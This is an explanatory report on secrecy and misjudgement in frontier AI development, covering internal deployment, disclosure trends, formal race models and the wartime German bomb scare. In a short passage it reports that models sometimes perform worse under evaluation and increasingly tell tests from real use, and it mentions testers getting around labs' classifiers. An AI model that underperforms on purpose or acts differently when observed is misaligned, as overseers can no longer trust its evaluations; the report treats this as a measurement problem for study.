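# Who knows what about frontier AI development: secrecy and misjudgement among labs and governments

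## What can be hidden in AI development, and from whom

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, known as labs, do this work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. Their most advanced models are called frontier models. Labs sell access to some of their models and keep others for their own staff. They publish some test results but not others, and mostly say little about how they train their models.

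Decisions about the technology therefore rest on partial knowledge. An executive deciding how long to test a new model has to guess how close the nearest rival is, and a legislator drafting a safety rule has to guess what the companies already have running. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. This creates a risk of miscalculation, in which a party makes a harmful decision because it has misjudged a rival's capability, progress or intentions.

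### How a lab makes a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a model already in use. Four steps matter most for secrecy: pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use and release.

After gathering and filtering its data, the lab pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns at this stage to predict the next piece of text. The run takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Two numbers summarise it: training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

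Loss falls predictably as compute grows, so a lab can estimate a large model's final loss before training ends. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how. The company trained small models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their results, where C is compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants estimated from the small runs. Shortly after the large run started, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. A lab can therefore have a fair idea of how well a model will predict text before outsiders know that the run exists. It can also keep the data, the model's design, the compute and the loss private.

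A pretrained model predicts text but makes a poor assistant, so the lab trains it further. In reinforcement learning, the lab sets the model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used. This shift makes progress easier to hide, because outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a pretraining run from a company's chips and spending, but they cannot detect a well-chosen set of training tasks that way.

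A company can use a trained model internally before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) write that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they lack the refusals and filters in the customer version. They add that such a model may also read the company's private code, change parts of it and launch training runs, and that engineers can retrain it and connect it to other systems at any time because no customer depends on a stable version.

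*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists fairly mundane facts about internal use that matter to outsiders: the tasks that models perform, how long they run without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. No standard procedure exists for reporting these facts, though some information about internal use still comes out. Anthropic, for example, revealed that its staff had become about four times as productive, on average, with its Mythos Preview model. Incidents are harder to trace. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, recorded tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses. The database would therefore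 not include an accident that a lab contained internally.

Releasing a model ends part of the secrecy around it, because rivals and researchers can then test its behaviour for themselves. They can do this whether the lab offers access only through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run. They still cannot reconstruct the model's training history from its answers, and only the company has the full record of how people use it. Release also does not reveal the company's plans, such as the size of its next training run or how it will divide computing power between research and customers.

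### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes one party lacks a fact that another already knows. For example, OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4 took, but its rivals do not. Economists call this hidden information, and the party that has it can reveal it with one truthful statement.

Hidden action, by contrast, concerns what another party does. A government may have an accurate description of a lab's safety rules but no way to see whether staff follow them. Kwon and Casper argue that using models internally makes this problem much worse. A model used only inside a company generates none of the user reports, press coverage, independent research and scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market attracts whether or not its maker cooperates. They compare this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. They also describe current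 AI regulation as circular, because officials need information to oversee a system, but only oversight could compel a company to provide it.

Some facts are also unknown to everyone, including the labs, because the science of measuring AI models is weak. Many benchmarks, the field's standard tests, don't measure the skill they are meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues add that models sometimes perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and have become better at distinguishing a test from real use. A lab can therefore be wrong about what its model can do even if it runs every available test and publishes every score.

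Even the question of how fast AI is improving has no single answer. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the field lacks an interval scale, on which each extra point stands for the same amount of improvement. Without one, whether a new model counts as a big or small improvement depends on the test. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability metrics gave strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth did not. Models can also approach the limit of what existing tests can measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation organisation METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could then measure without new tasks.

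Disclosure does little to solve this last problem directly, but secrecy makes it worse. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot repeat the work to check it, and the people best placed to improve the measurements often work for the companies being studied.

### Who sees what

The table shows each party's usual position. Individual cases vary a lot, and a lab can choose to share more or less through most of these channels.

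| Party | What it normally sees | Through which channel |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's researchers | Their own project in detail; other teams' work where the lab allows it | Direct access to code, training runs and unreleased models |
| A lab's executives and board | Executives: plans, budgets and test results. Directors: what executives and committees bring to them | Internal reports, safety committees, board meetings |
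| Rival labs | Released models and published papers; fragments about methods and plans | Their own tests, newly hired staff, the press |
| Outside evaluators | The models and documents that the lab agrees to share | Temporary access, confidential documents, written questions, interviews |
| The home government | What the law obliges labs to report; results of voluntary tests | Filings, government testing institutes, briefings, whistleblowers |
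| Foreign governments | Released models, published research, visible construction and trade | Open sources and intelligence collection |
| The public | Products and whatever companies choose to announce | Everyday use, independent benchmarks, journalists, leaks |

A lab's own board may not know what the lab is doing. When OpenAI's directors removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, they said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Mollman, 2023). In May 2024 the company announced a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major releases and can delay them (OpenAI, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, writes more sceptically that the committee "supposedly" holds an effective right of approval. The committee's remit extends to development, but its power over releases does not by itself cover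 a model that staff use without releasing it.

Rival labs probably learn more about each other from people who change jobs than from documents. Fortune (2026) published figures from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures don't show what information anyone passed on, but a researcher who knows which approaches failed at one lab is unlikely to forget it after moving to another.

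Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but labs decide what to show them. For its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that the assessment relies substantially on non-public evidence, so readers have to take part of it on trust. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some reporting.

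Governments also keep secrets. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, note that states have strategic reasons to conceal how they use AI in diplomacy, intelligence and security, and that their suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose it. This can make the most consequential uses the hardest to see.

The public is the last to learn about unreleased models, often from employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who believed that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Readers could not test the models themselves. Anthropic itself concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside companies can. Anthropic (2026) has promised to share some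 of what it learns from such evidence through a research body, the Anthropic Institute. That helps, but the company still chooses what to share.

### From open papers to closed reports

OpenAI's founding statement said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code (quoted in Fortune, 2015). Publishing was then normal across the field. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, in a public paper in 2017.

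OpenAI qualified the promise in its later Charter, saying that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. The break came in March 2023, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method from its technical report on the model, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. The report did include exam scores, safety findings and a chart of loss against compute. But OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the chart, so readers could see that its forecast of the model's loss had been accurate but not how much compute the training run had used.

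Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher quoted there said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

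*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and assessed new companies in the last round. Some reversals are still clear. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Companies that released downloadable weights were not necessarily open about other matters. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all influential developers of such models, averaged only 30.

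At least one lab leader has questioned the trend toward secrecy. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success with open models, a questioner asked Altman whether OpenAI would release some weights and publish some research. According to VICE, he replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a change was not its highest priority.

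### The case for secrecy and the case against

Competition is the simplest reason for labs to keep quiet. After the GPT-4 launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). He expected misuse to become a stronger reason for secrecy over time, because capable models would make it easy to cause great harm, and he said of the earlier policy of openness, "We were wrong." Mollman suggests another motive, the risk of copyright suits over training data.

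Security is another argument for limiting disclosure. A detailed account of a lab's safeguards can help someone evade them, and a description of its internal systems can help a thief. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a lab announced it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research. On that view, even some accurate disclosures could make development less safe.

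Critics reply that secrecy removes the main check on companies that the law barely constrains. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, so outsiders could not tell in the meantime whether it had tested the model. OpenAI issued no safety document for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in the article, complains that the companies "do the homework and grade the homework". Kolt and colleagues argue that with more disclosure, developers could learn from one another's failures and officials could direct rules at actual risks. They note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad models on which most current AI products rest.

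Much of this disagreement shrinks once one specifies who would receive the information. Sutskever's objection to publishing a training method does not apply to telling a regulator about a dangerous test result. Kolt and colleagues would send details of architecture, compute and upcoming training runs to governments only. They would share safety tests, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute reports themselves. Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries, sometimes after a delay, and reserve sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

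Some information is hard to sort, and Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for making a model behave as intended fits both of their categories, because it is both a safeguard and a commercial asset. Their scheme also requires officials who can understand technical reports and protect them from theft. Any such arrangement needs a recipient that the lab and its home government are willing to trust, which excludes the government of a rival state.

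## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Researchers have examined the worry that disclosure prompts rivals to speed up using race models, which are simplified games where several teams compete to build a dangerous technology first and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. Results differ on whether knowing a rival's progress makes the race safer, mainly because the models make different assumptions about how reliably a small lead wins and how bad it is to come second.

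### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known race model. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability x is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

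A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1 point. If μ is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so the less careful one usually wins. If μ is 10, precautions rarely change the result.

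Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its payoff from doing so is just under s − Δ, the chance that its own less careful project works. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

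The winner's safety is min(1, Δ/e), where Δ is the leader's lead and e is the enmity between the teams. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would gain by undercutting it on safety, and if it were less safe, it would be taking extra risk for no benefit. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with safety 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.6. If the teams are exactly level, the winner's safety is zero and disaster is certain.

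### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compared this public condition with a private one, in which each team knows only its own capability, and a no-information one, in which teams don't know even their own. For each condition, they looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The derivation is short for two teams with e = 1.

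With no information, both teams choose the same s and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. When e = 1, this gives s = 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster at μ = 1, while both teams are completely safe at μ = 2.

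In the private condition, a stronger team can choose more safety and still beat a weaker one. Suppose each team chooses s = kx for some constant k, so its score is (1 − k)x. A team that cuts its safety by ε then overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) stronger than itself. Balancing gain against loss as before gives k = 1/(1 + e), or one half when e = 1. The stronger team always wins, and the stronger of two random draws averages 2μ/3. The winner's average safety is therefore 1/3 at μ = 1 and 2/3 at μ = 2, so the risks of disaster are 67% and 33%.

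In the public condition, the winner's safety depends only on the gap. The average gap between two random draws is μ/3, so at μ = 1 the winner's average safety is again 1/3 and the risk is 67%. At μ = 2 the average gap is 2/3, but safety is complete at a gap of 1, so a larger gap adds none. This ceiling lowers average safety to 7/12, and the risk is 42%.

The table adds the results for lower enmity, from the same formulas.

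| Chance of disaster, two teams | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 67% | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| Public information | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every column of the table. Armstrong and colleagues called this result an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge, and concluded that "we'd be better off not knowing".

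The comparison between private and public information is less one-sided. When μ = 1 and enmity is 0.5, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. The winner's safety is Δ/e in the public condition and x/(1 + e) in the private one, so enmity has a stronger effect when information is public. Private races are dangerous when both teams are weak (small x), and public races when the teams are close (small Δ). A higher μ favours private information because the chance that both teams are weak shrinks with 1/μ², while the chance that they are close shrinks only with 1/μ.

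More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 80% with no information and 83% in the other two conditions. The exception is a private race in which capability matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two to five teams lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the no-information condition, because teams knew their own resources but nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is less true of a lab that can forecast the loss of its next large model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Labs can no longer choose not to know their own capability, so the remaining choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low,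 and otherwise keeping private knowledge secret. They added that such secrecy could make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### When luck also decides the winner

The original model has a sharp edge. A team that is ahead by one thousandth wins for certain, so the last bit of corner-cutting can be worth the whole prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed that edge. Their model has two states with the same capabilities, safety choices and enmity as before. Each state's performance is k = x − s, but the better performer is now only more likely to win. State i's chance is

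exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

In the original model, two equally capable states that know they are equal give up all safety. In a logistic contest, they can keep some or all of it. A state that cuts its safety level, s, by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and the win is worth s × e. It loses ε in the half of cases it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = 2/(e·m), again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, the two rivals are completely safe at m = 2, half safe at m = 4 and only 20% safe at m = 10. They know they are equal in every case, so this knowledge is dangerous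 only when a small edge is likely to settle the race.

Public knowledge also has a benefit, since states that learn they are far apart compete less. In the private condition, a strong state cannot be sure that its rival is weak, and a weak state may gamble because it assumes it is behind. As decisiveness (m) falls from a very high level, the danger from close public races fades quickly, because the odds in those races respond most to small changes. A weak state's gamble in a private race changes more slowly, so public knowledge becomes safer than private once m is low enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the crossover at m = 6 in simulations with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. They also proved that no information is never riskier than private information, so that part of the 2013 result still holds.

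A decisiveness of 6 is quite high. At that level, a state that takes no precautions beats an equally capable, fully safe rival 99.8% of the time. With those values of μ and e, then, publicity is the more dangerous condition only if taking no precautions almost guarantees victory over such a rival. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive".

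They concede that m is hard to measure, but suggest inferring it from how certain the participants are about the remaining steps. By that measure, most races would become more decisive towards the end. If so, disclosure helps most early on, when the participants probably feel the least need for it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. The Soviet Union revealed a close contest when it publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States gave its delayed satellite programme new priority and launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no comparable race. These cases fit the model, but they are few and differ in much besides secrecy, so they show little more than that the mechanism is plausible.

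In the basic version of their model, only the winner uses the technology. Another version lets the loser cause a disaster too, since a losing state may also run dangerous tests. When the loser's safety has more effect on the overall risk, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and total risk rises under all three information conditions. This matters for AI because a lab in second place still trains and runs its own models.

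### What people did in an experimental race

Both models assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had them play companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 experimental currency units.

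Unsafe moves also raised the risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything earned in the game. The risk equalled the share of rounds played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For instance, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then ran exploratory analyses, with main regressions covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When the race was level and a player had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of switching to Unsafe by 80% to 90%.

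The evidence is weaker for a second pattern, the one the paper's title refers to, in which people who were behind played Unsafe more often. The effect of race position after two Safe moves was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also depended on the player's move in the previous round. The researchers warn against reading the results as cause and effect, since each move depends on the whole history of the game.

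All players could see their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding any of these would have made play safer. Each player's risk also affected only that player, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. The experiment does suggest that people react to what a rival does as well as to where the rival stands. Players can copy a rival's recklessness when they see it, but hiding the rival's moves would also prevent them from copying its caution.

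### Rivals that can respond to each other

In both race models, chance sets capabilities once and each team chooses its safety once. Real labs keep developing, and they can speed up or slow down after seeing what others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that a one-shot model such as the 2013 one does not allow for this.

In one model, two firms advance a technology until they stop for good, and advancing it risks disaster. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by that point in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, the first to stop may fall far behind before its rival responds.

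Fudenberg and Koh calculate how quickly firms must detect that a rival has stopped in order to rule out endless racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it, λ the rate of disaster while the race continues, and r the rate at which firms discount the future. Endless racing is an equilibrium if the detection rate is below rα/(λ − α + β). With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.25, the threshold is 1/15, so if firms take more than 15 units of time on average to notice that a rival has stopped, both can rationally race until disaster. Other equilibria, in which they stop, may still exist.

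*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, about pacing, or deliberately limiting speed so that safety work can keep up. Firms choose a speed between 0 and 1 while safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm moves ahead of that knowledge. A firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time L, until it deploys its AI model. A firm that secretly races can therefore build up a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone else finds out.

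The effect of this lag depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, firms will not pace themselves, however short the lag. If it is high enough, they can pace themselves however long the lag, because even secret racing would not benefit them. At levels in between, they can do so only if the lag is short. For example, take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant disaster rate of 0.75 whenever capability exceeds safety. The paper's formula then gives a longest workable lag of about 0.27 units of time, during which a cheating firm could gain a lead of 0.13. These units do not translate into months, but in this example a small hidden lead is enough to undo restraint.

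Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with almost as much access as an employee, could shorten the lag. Armstrong and his colleagues asked what happens when a team learns how capable its rival is, but firms that are trying to pace themselves need to know whether the rival has kept to the agreed speed. A lab could in principle show that it had kept to a limit while revealing little about its methods.

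Whether a narrowing gap between rivals makes a race safer depends partly on how the laggard expects to gain from the technology. In the original model, a tie is the most dangerous position. But according to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a highly hostile laggard that is close to the leader will cut corners to gamble for advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

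### When second place is worth something

The race models award a single prize, and enmity determines how much of its value the loser misses. A company that comes second in a commercial market may still earn a great deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the 2013 model to study a pledge by every firm to give away a share τ of any extremely large profits. The pledge gives firms less to lose by coming second. If they regard the donation as d times as bad as a disaster, with d between 0 and 1, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

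If τ = 0.5 and d = 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. For two teams with public capabilities and μ = 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 49%. If the firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall to 0.5 and the risk to 42%. At that level of enmity, public information is safer than private information, as the table above shows. Sharing the prize can therefore change whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. The result depends on firms believing that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

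Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they build the technology. Such firms would have reason to welcome a credible way to stop one another, but learning each other's capabilities would not give them one.

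### When labs choose what to reveal

In the public condition, everyone knows the truth, but in practice a lab decides what to announce, and a rival has to judge whether the announcement is true and why the lab made it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that unsupported boasts do not create public information, and that Soviet exaggeration about missiles in the 1950s spurred an American build-up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a model of safety warnings to show that true statements can also have side effects.

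In this model a lab finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can take precautions, such as repairing vulnerable software. But advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so a warning is also a sign of progress. A rival may respond by speeding up, which hurts an advanced lab more because its lead is more valuable.

Ding gives a numerical example in which 70% of labs with dangerous findings are advanced, and a rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that it faces an advanced lab is above 60%. If the law forced every lab to publish, that chance would stay at 70% and the rival would always speed up. When publication is voluntary, 18% of advanced labs with dangerous findings issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. A lab that issues a warning then has a 60% chance of being advanced, which leaves the rival indifferent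 between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings. The rival believes everything in the warning, but also takes into account that the labs with the most to reveal are the most likely to stay silent.

Rewarding labs for public warnings produces more warnings, but it also makes rivals more likely to react to each one. In the example, a modest reward lowers the risk of an accident, but a large one raises it above the level with no warnings. If a lab's only reason to speak is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk on average. This is because the rival's reaction hurts the lab, so the lab speaks only when the precautions help it more than the reaction hurts it.

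A confidential channel to defenders works better than public warnings. In the example, the rival reacts to 61% of public warnings. Adding a confidential channel cuts this to 8% and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large. These figures come from chosen parameters and are not estimates for real labs, but they strengthen the case for confidential reports to regulators or trusted third parties. They also narrow the information-hazard argument, because the danger in this model comes from a competitor overhearing a message meant for defenders.

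Some evidence suggests that labs react to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But that was a contest over a mathematical result, so it is weak evidence of whether a lab would also cut its safety testing.

### When beliefs about a rival are wrong

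Players in the private condition know the true range of their rival's possible capabilities and how likely each one is, but not which one the rival has. They also know that the rival is rational. Real decision-makers can be wrong about both the probabilities and the rival's rationality.

In a variant of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm suspects its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Faster detection then encourages a firm to stop first, because its rival can respond sooner, but it also encourages the firm to keep going, because it loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped.

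Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is rational, with profit and risk at their earlier values. If news of a stop takes 2 units of time on average to arrive, one possible equilibrium is that both firms stop immediately. If the average delay falls to 1.25, a rational firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped, so rational firms always race. If it falls below about 0.83, a firm does better by stopping first, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between firms that distrust each other, a partial improvement in transparency can therefore make the race less safe, even though a larger improvement would make it safer.

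Mistakes about capability can matter even more. In the original model with e = 1, a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.6 chooses safety of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If it believes its lead is only 0.1, it cuts safety to 0.1 and runs a 90% risk, although it would have won with far more care. Accurate information about the rival would bring the risk back down to 40%. But a leader that had overestimated its lead would learn that it had to cut safety to stay in front, which would raise the risk. The value of disclosure therefore depends partly on which mistake people tend to make. In the wartime race for the atomic bomb, the Americans overestimated their rival.

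## The German atomic bomb and the missile gap

American and British fears of a German atomic bomb began with real evidence. Scientists in Nazi Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938. Many people believed Germany might be two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum, an online archive of the Manhattan Project. Germany was also accumulating heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to The New York Review of Books, no one could think of any use for it except to cause a chain reaction in uranium.

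Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the United States moved from studying the bomb to building it. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no access to intelligence about German work and was reasoning from what his own scientists thought possible. His conclusion also supported the faster programme he wanted.

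Compton was right about what the Germans knew. But at about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Each side assumed that the other shared its view of whether a bomb was feasible, so the Americans inferred that Germany was building one and the Germans inferred that nobody was. Secrecy probably helped the Allies, because Germany might have reconsidered if it had learned the scale of the American project.

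### What Alsos found, and why the project went on

British intelligence could have corrected the American mistake because it had better sources in Germany, including Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, since it could easily follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates this conclusion to the summer of 1943 and adds that British scientists apparently made no intense effort to alert their American colleagues.

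The British did inform the Manhattan Project's intelligence officers. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, replied in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wanted an explanation for every report of German uranium stocks and early research, a standard that hardly any intelligence from outside Germany could have met.

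Other leaders changed their minds sooner. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense.

The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies, reached Strasbourg in November 1944. The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023) recounts that the mission's main target there, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away but had left his papers and calculations behind. From these papers and other evidence, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies had seized Germany's materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

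The correction did not stop the project, because the bomb's purpose had gradually changed from deterring Germany to use against Japan. Vannevar Bush, a senior science adviser, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if Japan were the target. According to the CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, questioned whether to continue, even though it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make one.

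Two scientists later described how much the belief that Germany might build a bomb had mattered to them. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter in 1939 warning Roosevelt about atomic weapons, said that had he known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (*Newsweek*, 1947, quoted in Emery-Xu et al.). The physicist Joseph Rotblat said that he resigned from Los Alamos as soon as he learned, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their project long before (quoted in Underwood, *Joseph Rotblat*, 2009).

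Both men were speaking after the event, and Rotblat published his story only in 1985. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual version. Still, fear of Germany drew many scientists into the project, and Rotblat was the only one to leave Los Alamos when that reason disappeared. That fear seems to have mattered much more for starting the work than for continuing it.

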